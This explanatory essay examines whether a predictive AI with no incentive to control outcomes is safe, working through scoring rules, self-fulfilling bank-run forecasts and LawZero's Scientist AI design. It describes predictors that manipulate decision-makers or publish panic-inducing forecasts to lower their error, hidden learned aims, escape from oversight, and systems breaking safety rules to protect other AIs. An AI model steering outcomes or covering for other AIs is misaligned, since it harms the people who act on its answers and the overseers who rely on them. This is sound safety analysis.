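# Is a predictive AI safe if it has no incentive to control outcomes?

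## What a control incentive is, and how predictions change outcomes

A predictive AI, or predictor, is a system that only outputs probabilities or forecasts in answer to questions. For example, someone asks how likely a drug is to pass its trial, or a bank is to fail this month, and the system returns a number. Writers on AI safety have long discussed such systems as "oracle AI", hoping that a machine that only answers questions would be easier to keep safe than an agent, which picks actions in pursuit of a goal.

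The most developed current version of the idea is Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a predictor that learns only to estimate probabilities and has no incentive to influence what happens after it answers. Whether that is enough for safety depends partly on what "incentive" means. It also depends on how people act on the forecasts they read, which the standard theory of forecasting leaves out.

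### Why honesty pays when forecasts change nothing

Training a forecaster requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The simplest is squared error. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let p be the forecast. The error is (p − y)², and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Now suppose the true chance of the event is q. The expected error is

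q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² grows with the distance between the forecast p and the true chance q, and is zero only when they are equal. The term q(1 − q) remains even for a perfect forecaster, because it measures how uncertain the event is. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and close to zero for an event that is almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. If the true chance is 30%, an honest forecaster expects an error of 0.21, and one who says 50% expects 0.25. A scoring rule is strictly proper when only the honest report gives the best expected score. Squared error (also known as the Brier score) is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score that developers use to train language models.

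All of this treats q as a constant. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that explicitly assumes neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption without stating it. If the forecast can change q, then q(1 − q) is no longer fixed, and the forecaster can reduce its error by moving q closer to 0 or 1.

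### Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it is about, because people see it and act on it. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. When a navigation service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers choose that road and it soon fills up.

The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that made it wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p, and if R is continuous, at least one such p must exist, because a continuous curve drawn from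 the left edge of a square to the right must meet the diagonal somewhere. Such a forecast is called self-consistent, or a fixed point, because it is correct once its own effect is included.

If the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly, there may be no self-consistent forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose social distancing during an epidemic whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%. In this simplified example, distancing always keeps infections low. A forecast above 50% therefore leads to few infections and a forecast of 50% or less leads to many, so every possible forecast is wrong.

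In other cases there are several.

### A bank run with two correct forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's forecast of whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a smooth version of this example, with self-consistent forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. A version with one threshold is easier to work with. If the published forecast is below 40%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it is 40% or more, they rush to withdraw before others do, and the chance is 99%.

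| Published forecast | Chance of a run that follows | Self-consistent? | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Yes | 0.0475 |
| 39% | 5% | No | 0.1631 |
| 40% | 99% | No | 0.3580 |
| 99% | 99% | Yes | 0.0099 |

Only 5% and 99% are self-consistent, so a reader who relies on either gets an accurate number. When p equals q, the expected squared error is q(1 − q), which is 0.0475 in the calm case and 0.0099 in the panic. A predictor that optimizes over its own influence on depositors therefore publishes 99% and causes the run. This lowers its expected squared error by 0.0376 and raises the chance of a run by 94 percentage points, and the score does not count the harm to depositors.

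The score also doesn't measure harm. If a low forecast instead led to a 1% chance of a run and a high one to 95%, the same predictor would publish 1% and help keep the bank open. It favours whichever outcome is easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that such manipulation could make the world more predictable but worse in ways people care about, such as inflation, crime and health care.

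### Stable and optimal predictors

A trained model makes many forecasts for many people, so the machine-learning version of the theory compares whole models. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supplied the framework. Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once someone deploys it. Let Risk(θ, D) be the expected error of model θ on data D. The performative risk of a model is its error on the data that it brings about:

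PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The model is evaluated on data that it also influences, so "a good model" can mean two different things.

A model φ is performatively stable if Risk(φ, D(φ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(φ)) for every θ.

A model φ is performatively optimal if Risk(φ, D(φ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error of any model when each is scored on the data its own deployment would produce. In the bank example, 5% and 99% are both stable, but only 99% is optimal. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that an operator can check stability with data from one deployment, but to check optimality, the operator has to know what would have happened under every other model.

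Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts. Let φ now be the model in use and θ a possible replacement:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

They call reducing Risk(θ, D(φ)) "learning", because it means fitting the world as it is more closely. The part in square brackets is "steering", the change in error that comes from changing the world. Suppose the newspaper has been publishing 5% and considers switching to 99%. On current data, a forecast of 99% in a world with a 5% chance has an expected error of 0.9311. The steering part is −0.9212, which brings the total down to 0.0099. Only the steering part favors the switch, and a training process that uses only existing data doesn't take it into account.

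The optimal forecast in the bank example is accurate, but optimal forecasts often are not. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. The chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where X is a feature equal to +1 or −1, μ is the feature's ordinary effect, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The model forecasts ½ + θX. The stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1, the stable model forecasts 75%, heads comes up 75% of the time, and the expected error is 0.1875. The optimal model forecasts about 83%, heads comes up about 77% of the time, and the expected error is 0.1833. Exaggerating the forecast adds some error, but it removes more by pushing the coin further from 50–50.

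Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is the normal case. Under mild smoothness assumptions, and excluding forecasts at the very edge of the range, the score-maximizing report is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations with squared error, reports were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. (The bank example is an exception because small changes to the forecast, away from the 40% line, do not affect what the depositors do.) A predictor that accounts for its own influence when maximizing its score can therefore change the outcome and also report an inaccurate forecast of it.

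### The control incentive

Whether a predictor has any reason to steer depends on how its score comes about, and causal influence diagrams make this visible. In such a diagram one node stands for the system's output, another for its score, and the rest for variables in the world, with an arrow running from each cause to its direct effects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the output to that variable and on to the score:

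output → variable → score

A system has a control incentive over some part of the world if its output can change that part and doing so would improve its score. The full term is "instrumental control incentive", because control is a means to a better score.

Both halves of the chain are necessary. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gave an earlier definition, called an intervention incentive, that did not require the system to be able to affect the variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) added that requirement, arguing that without it a chess program would always count as having an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even with no way to do so.

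The exact definition of a control incentive compares two expected scores. The first is the expected score of a system that gives its best possible output. The second is what that score would be if a variable X responded as though the output had been some other output d, while every other route from output to score stayed the same. There is a control incentive on X if the two scores differ for every optimal way of running the system. In symbols, E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], where U is the score and X_d is the value X would have taken under output d. In the bank example, suppose the recorded forecast stays at 99% but the depositors behave as though they had read 5%. The expected error rises from 0.0099 to 0.9311, so the predictor has a control incentive over the run.

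An incentive need not involve wishes or plans. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict a system's behaviour without knowing how it works inside, assuming the system is good enough at finding whatever raises its score. Under the criterion, a missing chain rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are. A complete chain shows only that some numbers would produce an incentive, not how strong it would be. The analyst also has to get the arrows right, because if outcomes affect the score by a route the designers overlooked, the diagram will show no incentive where there is one.

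Everitt, Ortega and colleagues drew the diagram for a question-answering system that gets a reward when its answers turn out to be correct. People read the answer and react, so the answer affects the world, which in turn affects the reward. In their example, a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within the week, which scares off the investors who were keeping it in business.

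### Influence without an incentive

A system influences any variable its output changes, whether or not that change affects its score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues explicitly say that side effects do not count as control incentives. Even if every optimal policy pushes a variable in the same direction, there is no control incentive if no arrow leads from that variable to the score.

Their example is a service that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The posts change users' opinions, which in turn affect what they click, so the service has a control incentive over opinions. It may do best by showing people material that makes them angry and easy to predict. The proposed fix is to score the service on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The service then has no incentive to change what people like, though it still has a reason to show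 them things they like. The posts it shows will still change people's opinions.

Scientist AI's training also aims to stop outcomes from affecting the predictor's score. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require the predictor to learn from a fixed dataset, with no signal that rewards or selects it for the effects of releasing its answers. This consequence-invariant training doesn't change the effect of a forecast on depositors. In the bank example, a published 99% forecast shifts the chance of a run by 94 points, regardless of why it was published.

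Removing a prediction's influence on outcomes altogether would defeat its purpose. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. For example, some school districts in the United States predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help those pupils and prove the prediction wrong. Heitzig worries about cases where several answers are self-consistent, meaning that each would be correct if the oracle gave it, because any rule for choosing among them then affects what happens. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, makes the same point, noting that even a purely predictive AI could in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give.

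### Three readings of "safe"

The claim being tested is that a predictor is safe if it has no control incentive over the outcomes it forecasts. "Safe" can mean at least three things.

- No aimed steering: nothing in the predictor or its training picks answers for the effects of releasing them.
- No serious harm from the predictor: releasing its answers does not lead to serious harm, aimed or otherwise.
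- No serious harm from the system in use: the same holds for the whole arrangement of predictor, operators, users and any software that acts on the answers.

Proponents of Scientist AI do not defend all of these. Bengio and colleagues confine their safety argument to harm from hidden goals in the predictor. They also assume a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm too much. Their argument does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that others build on the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

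The bank example shows how much the readings differ. A predictor with no control incentive may still publish 99%, since that forecast is accurate once published. The bank then very probably fails, although the predictor didn't steer anything on purpose. In the version where a low forecast leads to a 1% chance of a run, a predictor that does optimize over its influence deliberately steers the outcome, and this calms everyone down. A predictor that publishes a harmless 5% may also answer private questions. A speculator who has bet against the bank could ask it how likely each of several rumours is to start a run, get honest answers, and then spread the most effective one.

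## The argument that a predictor without the incentive is safe

The main safety argument proposes stopping the outcomes that a forecast causes from affecting its score. Squared error rewards a predictor for pushing depositors into a panic, and developers who want honest forecasts could look for a scoring rule that doesn't. But Oesterheld and colleagues worked out how much a better rule can help, and their results are discouraging, so the main argument leaves the scoring rule alone.

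### Why a better scoring rule is not enough

Sometimes a forecast affects the event only weakly, so that raising the forecast by 10 points moves the chance of the event by less than 10 points. Exactly one forecast is then self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that even then, every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes gives a different, inaccurate forecast a better expected score.

For squared error, a short calculation gives the size of the inaccuracy. Let R(p) again be the chance of the event once someone publishes the forecast p. The expected error is

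p² − 2pR(p) + R(p)

Unless the best-scoring forecast is 0% or 100%, it lies where the slope of this expression is zero, which means

p − R(p) = R′(p) × (p − ½)

The left side is the gap between the forecast and the truth. R′(p) measures how strongly the outcome responds to a small change in the forecast. In the biased coin example, R′(p) was 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast was 83%, which is 33 points above 50%. The gap is therefore 0.2 × 33, or about 7 points, and heads came up only 77% of the time. The forecast exaggerates more when it has more influence on the outcome and when it is further from 50%.

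For other scoring rules, the gap is at most LG/γ. At the chosen forecast, L is how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast, and G and γ are the slope and curvature of the score that an honest forecaster would expect. A rule with a small slope relative to its curvature would therefore keep forecasts nearly honest. Such rules exist for yes-or-no questions, and for any given limit on the forecast's influence, a designer can choose one that makes the gap as small as they like.

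However, these rules are hard to use. The penalty for the same small misreport can be exponentially larger near 67% than near 50%, so a model trained this way might forecast well in one range and badly in another. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that every rule with the desired accuracy has this defect. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule works. When the forecast's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

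They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring report was on average 0.100 away from the truth, which is about the distance produced by overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. It was farther from the self-consistent forecast, at 0.152 on average. Real audiences don't react at random, so these figures don't predict how large the errors would be in practice.

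### Cutting the path from output to score

Developers can remove a control incentive by breaking the chain from output to score, and there are several places to do it.

In a counterfactual oracle, a random device occasionally erases an answer before anyone reads it. Developers score only the erased answers, so an answer that people read can change the world but earns no score. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on oracles tried to remove the influence of predictions altogether, for instance by asking about worlds that the oracle cannot affect. The drawback of a counterfactual oracle is that its answer describes a world in which nobody saw it. A newspaper would learn how likely a bank run is if no forecast is printed, but printing the forecast may change that likelihood a lot.

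Another method changes how the model learns. Developers train a neural network by computing a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the network improve its score. When a forecast affects the outcome, one part of the gradient moves the forecast toward the outcome, and the other moves the outcome toward the forecast. A stop-gradient removes the second part by treating the outcome as a constant. For squared error, this leaves 2(p − R(p)), where p is the forecast and R(p) is the outcome it leads to. This is zero exactly when the forecast is self-consistent, meaning p = R(p).

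Treutlein and Hudson proved in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that such training settles on a self-consistent forecast if it starts close enough to that forecast and the outcome there responds less than one-for-one to changes in the forecast. Ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes has the same effect, because each recorded outcome enters the calculation as a fixed number. Trial-and-error learning does not, because an algorithm that tries many forecasts and keeps the one with the best average score would find the 99% forecast that causes the bank run.

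The simplest way to remove the incentive is to take all the labels (the correct answers used in training) from a fixed dataset. A model's answer today can't change whether a bank failed in 2008, so the model gains nothing by trying to influence outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson argue that a model trained on such data may learn a good picture of the world and learn to match its forecasts to that picture, without learning to influence outcomes.

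Zero-sum scoring leaves predictors able to influence decisions but removes their reward for doing so. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson considers a decision-maker who asks what would happen under each of several actions and then picks one. Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. If a single predictor with a logarithmic score is honest, the decision-maker picks the first action, and the predictor has an expected score of −0.69. If it reports that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker picks the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because that action's outcome is easier to predict.

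Two predictors can instead answer the same question, with each one receiving its own score minus the other's. Under this zero-sum score, steering the decision-maker toward an action with more predictable results raises both predictors' scores equally, so neither gains from it. Hudson proved that, with a suitable decision rule, every equilibrium leads to the decision-maker's preferred action and an honest forecast of its results. In an equilibrium, no predictor could do better by changing only its own report. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this result. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without the zero-sum score learned to manipulate a simulated decision-maker, and the quality of its decisions soon stopped improving. With the zero-sum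 score, decision quality kept rising.

### Training toward a fixed target

Scientist AI builds on the fixed-dataset approach, but its designers also want to rule out goals that nobody intended. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training as starting from a random network and ending at a Bayesian posterior, both of which it considers harmless. The random network almost certainly has no goals, because pursuing a goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices. The risk is that the network picks up goals during training.

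A Bayesian posterior is calculated from a prior and data. The prior gives a starting weight to every possible explanation of how the world works, with more weight on simpler ones. The calculation then shifts weight toward the explanations that fit the data better. The probability of an event is the average of the explanations' predictions, using the new weights. No step depends on whether publishing the answer would do good or harm. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only at the posterior.

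A predictor could also pick up goals from its training data. People write to persuade, flatter and get their way, and a system trained to continue their text may imitate this. *AI Safety* suggests that such imitation could be why some current systems break safety rules to protect other AIs. The Scientist AI design therefore converts most text into records of who claimed what. For example, a page from the Flat Earth Society becomes a record that the society published certain statements in 2025, and the predictor separately estimates whether they are true. For similar reasons, the predictor doesn't start from an existing language model.

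The central rule bans training signals that depend on the effects of releasing an answer. It applies to the training objective, updates to the network, and the choice among saved copies of the network. It covers actual, predicted, and desired effects, whether good or bad.

The predictor can still be trained to predict consequences. In the bank example, training can penalize it for misjudging how likely a run is after the newspaper prints the 99% figure. But training must not penalize it because the run happened, or keep a copy of the network because it would have led to fewer bank failures.

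The predictor also has to handle questions about its own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues have it treat a published answer as an intervention from outside. How likely is a run if the newspaper prints 5%? How likely is it if the newspaper prints 99%? Each question has one correct answer, and the predictor can give both without choosing which number to print. Software outside the predictor makes that choice, under rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions during training is still an open problem. (If someone later records the effects of a published forecast, they may enter the dataset for a future training run.)

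### A formal test for ignoring consequences

The ban covers explicit signals, but training might favor some outcomes in less obvious ways. To cover those cases, Bengio and colleagues define indifference to outcomes as a kind of symmetry.

The prior gives heads and tails equal probability for a coin toss next year. We can imagine swapping heads and tails in every possible future, along with everything that depends on the toss, while leaving the past unchanged. A predictor with no stake in the result should give the same probabilities after the swap as before.

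The general version uses shuffles. A shuffle σ is a one-to-one rearrangement of possible worlds that keeps the past of each world and leaves the prior probability of every event unchanged. Write Q(y | x) for the predictor's probability of y given x, and σx and σy for the shuffled versions of x and y. The predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every shuffle that turns the question into another one it can answer. A training process is consequence-invariant if an update from one predictor to another is exactly as likely as the update between their shuffled versions.

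This definition rules out the most direct way an objective can favor one outcome over another. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but deploying the first makes event E more likely and deploying the second makes event F more likely. Suppose also that some shuffle exchanges E and F. An objective that gives the first predictor a better score because it makes E more likely would have to give the second a better score after the shuffle. An invariant objective gives each predictor the same score before and after, so it can't rank them on this basis.

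The posterior passes the test, and the proof is short. Let P₀ be the prior and D the dataset. The posterior probability of y given x is

P₀(x and y and D) / P₀(x and D)

A shuffle replaces x and y with σx and σy. It does not affect the data D, because they lie in the past. It also preserves the prior probability of every event, so the numerator and denominator of the fraction keep their values and the posterior is unchanged.

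A predictor that answers 50% to every question also passes, so the test doesn't measure accuracy. A partly trained predictor will usually fail because its mistakes won't be symmetric, so Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process. They concede that it would be hard to verify from a system's behavior. They also leave open exactly how the informal ban relates to the formal symmetry. They argue that an objective with the symmetry can't contain the most direct kind of banned signal, but they don't show the reverse. A developer who finds no banned signal in the training code therefore can't yet conclude that training has the symmetry.

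### A random walk that the forecast controls

Bengio and colleagues illustrate what the symmetry prevents and what it permits with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time. Before each step, the predictor publishes a forecast of the chance that the marker will move right. Any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in that range is correct, and accuracy alone doesn't limit where the predictor could send the marker.

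The relevant shuffle swaps left and right. Invariance then requires the forecasts at any position and its mirror image to add up to 100%, so the forecast at zero has to be 50%. The table compares three ways of controlling the marker.

| Effect of the forecasts | Forecast of a right step at −3 | Forecast of a right step at +3 | Sum | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the marker toward +5 | 75% | 75% | 150% | No |
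| Pull the marker toward 0 | 75% | 25% | 100% | Yes |
| Push the marker away from 0 | 25% | 75% | 100% | Yes |

Steering toward +5 means pushing right from both −3 and +3, which breaks the symmetry, and so does steering toward any other target away from the center. The symmetry still allows a pull toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. If the marker instead moves around a ring from a random starting point, all positions are equivalent, so an invariant predictor can't steer toward any of them.

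The result also depends on the prior, which in the example makes all possible forecasts equally likely before training. If the prior instead assigned probability 1 to the predictor publishing one particular self-consistent set of forecasts, those forecasts would pass the test even if they moved the marker to +5. The symmetry removes preferences that training might add, but not expectations already in the prior.

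The protection this gives outside the example depends on how many such symmetries the real world has. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyze it. In the bank example, a printed forecast of 5% leads to calm with 95% probability, while a printed forecast of 99% leads to a run with 99% probability. Because these probabilities differ, no shuffle simply swaps the two cases, and the formal test gives little guidance on which forecast to print.

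### The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor

Even if the posterior is safe, no real network will match it exactly, so the last step of the argument concerns the imperfect predictors that training produces along the way.

The system's designers name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind a guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with deploying a system that never answers. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).) These probabilities come from the posterior, so a hazard that the data do not reveal doesn't count.

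Next, imagine generating a vast number of random networks and sorting them into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far each one is from the posterior. Some share of each band will be dangerous. R_shell is that share in the worst band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within any band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

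If at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any band of similar loss, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. In each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, the product of those two bounds. The overall chance is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed that product either. Comparing networks within a band keeps ordinary gains in accuracy from counting as a move toward danger.

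The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes coordination. Suppose the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to make each user more vulnerable over a long series of messages, and the guardrail would have to approve them. Say this takes 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that would make all of them is

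0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the resulting number is tiny almost entirely because the example treats the mistakes as independent. The same network judges every message, so one mistaken belief, such as that growing emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could produce thousands of wrong approvals. If the 10,000 mistakes always occurred together, the dangerous share would be 1%. The share for a real network is presumably somewhere between these two figures, but the example doesn't show where.

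An appendix to the same paper offers a version that doesn't need independent mistakes. Within a band, it bounds the dangerous share after training by

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

Here d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how unlikely it is that errors spread over all of them would form a harmful pattern. N is the number of error patterns that would lead to the harm. K₀ allows for random networks being unevenly spread within the band, and K allows for anything visible to the training process that happens to correlate with being dangerous. Because d is enormous, the last term should outweigh the others.

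Suppose errors point in random directions across a million questions, 10,000 of which matter for the harm. On average, 1% of the total squared error falls on those 10,000. Under the appendix's formula for this idealized case, the chance that as much as 2% does is below 10^−849. In a real network, however, some errors are much more common than others. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can collapse if the harmful errors are among the kinds that leave the loss almost unchanged, since a band contains many networks with such errors.

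### How much the theorem proves

Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem follows by algebra from the assumption that training does not enrich the dangerous set too much. Formally, the assumption requires only that C_bad be finite, which almost any training process could satisfy. If R_shell were 10^−20,000 and training still produced a dangerous predictor half the time, C_bad would be about 10^20,000. That is finite, so the theorem would hold, but it would not rule anything out. Whether the system is safe depends on the size of C_bad, which the theorem does not provide.

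The reason to expect a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training gives no signal that favors harm. This is a good reason, because rewarding outcomes is the most obvious way for training to find rare networks that cause them. But training can still favor some networks over others with the same loss, for example because they are easier to reach by small steps. If the favored networks are dangerous more often than the others, C_bad grows even though harm was never rewarded.

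Neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Sampling random networks won't give reliable estimates either, because they almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's, and the low-loss bands matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics for estimating how common rare states are. They also propose training many predictors and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. For C_bad, researchers could test whether features such as gradient size help identify a harmless stand-in for the dangerous set. If they do, the real C_bad may be large too.

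Readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad can rely on a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior behind the same guardrail. This result doesn't require a limit on enrichment, but it does assume that the posterior's answers, each acceptable on its own, don't add up to serious harm. It also offers no protection before training gets close to its target.

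### What training rewards and what a model learns

Perhaps the most serious objection is that a model can learn to do something that training never rewarded. Suppose two systems fit a historical dataset equally well, but one reports the posterior while the other picks whichever answer will turn out to be most accurate after the answer is released. They behave identically on questions about the past, because no answer can change what has already happened. Their answers differ only when people start acting on their forecasts, after training is over. A capable system of the second kind could infer from what it knows about people that some forecasts are self-fulfilling, even if it had never seen an example.

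*Joint Scoring Rules* lists this as one way steering could arise without being trained for. Treutlein and Hudson likewise warn that a model may pursue a different objective on new questions, even when the incentives in training are right.

People disagree about how likely this is. In a discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post, one commenter objected that the post assumed an advanced goal-seeking agent trapped in a box, whereas developers build predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating. The reply was that the model with the best fit may be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. If that is right, C_bad could be large even though no training signal refers to consequences. But a general system need not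 be a consequentialist, because it can be very good at working out consequences without using that ability to choose its outputs.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can predict the effects of an answer without choosing the answer for those effects. They add that only the posterior has zero loss, so a system that steers outcomes must deviate from it somewhere. To cause serious harm, it would have to deviate in a coordinated way across many safety questions, and such patterns are rare. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out.

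The bank example shows why this reply is strong. The predictor estimates how likely a run is if the newspaper prints 5% and if it prints 99%. The accurate estimates are 5% and 99%, and the predictor doesn't choose which one is printed. To bring about a panic, it would have to get one of the estimates wrong, for instance by predicting that a run would be much more likely than 5% if the newspaper printed 5%. The training objective penalizes such errors.

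The argument handles learned aims only if the wrong answers they produce can be detected during training. A historical dataset does not contain the effects of a forecast that nobody has published yet. The design assumes that the same causes will operate in the future as in the past, so that what the predictor learned from earlier bank runs constrains its answers about the next one. Bengio and colleagues also suggest adding simple cases to the dataset in which forecasts affect their own outcomes. How well the argument handles learned aims therefore depends largely on how accurately such hypothetical questions can be evaluated, which Fornasiere and colleagues identify as an open problem.

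In an experiment in *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson further trained models that had already learned to manipulate the simulated decision-maker. Removing the incentive reduced the manipulation in this small setting but did not eliminate it. Having two different predictions from the same model compete for a zero-sum score reduced it faster and further. The Scientist AI predictor would never have had the incentive, which should help, but the remaining manipulation is a reason to check what a model has learned as well as how developers trained it.

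One such test is to look at the predictor's reasoning. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. A hidden aim that affected the answers might show up in the explanation or make the probabilities inconsistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues admit this is a partial solution, since a network may contain information that never appears in words.

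### Harms outside the argument

The argument addresses only hidden goals in the predictor, so the predictor can still make mistakes. If it has too little data on a new kind of bank, it might predict that the bank is sound when it is about to fail. Depositors who relied on the forecast would then lose money, even though the predictor wasn't trying to influence them. Under the theorem's definition, this error isn't dangerous if the posterior based on the same data would have been wrong too.

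The safety argument also excludes misuse. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the trained predictor as "neither sycophant nor schemer" but not a saint either, because it can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle without giving that principle any weight. Bengio and colleagues also set aside queries designed to trick the system, and priors or datasets deliberately constructed so that the honest answer does harm.

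The same applies to agents built on top of the predictor. Software that uses the predictor to find which of a thousand plans is most likely to succeed, and then carries out that plan, pursues a goal even if the predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues intend for people to state such goals in code that others can audit.

Finally, the theorem covers a single predictor. If two newspapers publish forecasts about the same bank from different predictors, depositors react to both, so the correct forecast for one depends on what the other publishes. Bengio and colleagues have not shown that the guarantee holds when several of their predictors interact.

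## Which of several self-fulfilling predictions the system settles on

Suppose training works as intended and the predictor has no incentive to influence outcomes through its forecasts. In the bank example, it then has no reason to prefer 99% to 5%, even though 99% gets the better score. But the newspaper still has to print one number, and either number comes true once printed. Something other than the score must determine which number is printed, and therefore whether depositors panic.

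In Scientist AI, software outside the predictor chooses which prediction to release, and Bengio and colleagues ask that the released prediction be self-consistent where possible. Many prediction systems have no such step. Their operators train a model on recent data, use it, and retrain it when new data arrive. Which prediction the system settles on then depends on where this process starts and how each retraining changes the model.

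### Retraining on the bank run

Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks. Each month it publishes one forecast for all of them, then uses the share that had a run as its next forecast. This is a simple case of what Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, in which each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous one produced.

| First forecast | Share of banks with a run | Second forecast | Share of banks with a run |
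|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 39% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

In every row, the forecast settles after one retraining step, and later data give the newspaper no reason to change it. First forecasts of 39% and 40% lead to final forecasts 94 points apart. The first forecast might just reflect which years are in the newspaper's archive. Records from a calm decade might give 20%, and records that include a banking crisis might give 50%.

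Chance can also move the process from one stable forecast to the other. Suppose there are only five banks, runs at different banks are independent, and the newspaper has settled on 5%. In any month, there is about a 2.3% chance that two or more banks have a run. The next forecast would then be at least 40%, and depositors would panic. The chance of this happening at least once in 30 months is about 50%. To go back, at least four of the five banks would have to escape a run in the same month despite a 99% forecast, which has about a one in 20 million chance. Retraining on such small samples would therefore keep the forecast at 99% nearly all the time. A score-maximizing predictor would also choose 99%, although no step in this process compares the two forecasts' scores. With hundreds of banks, chance would practically never move the process between forecasts, so the starting point would determine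 which one it settles on.

This newspaper's method causes part of the trouble by ignoring which forecast came before each run. Scientist AI would avoid this by making a separate estimate for each printed forecast, so that data gathered under one forecast would not overwrite the estimate for another, but someone would still have to choose between the 5% and 99% forecasts.

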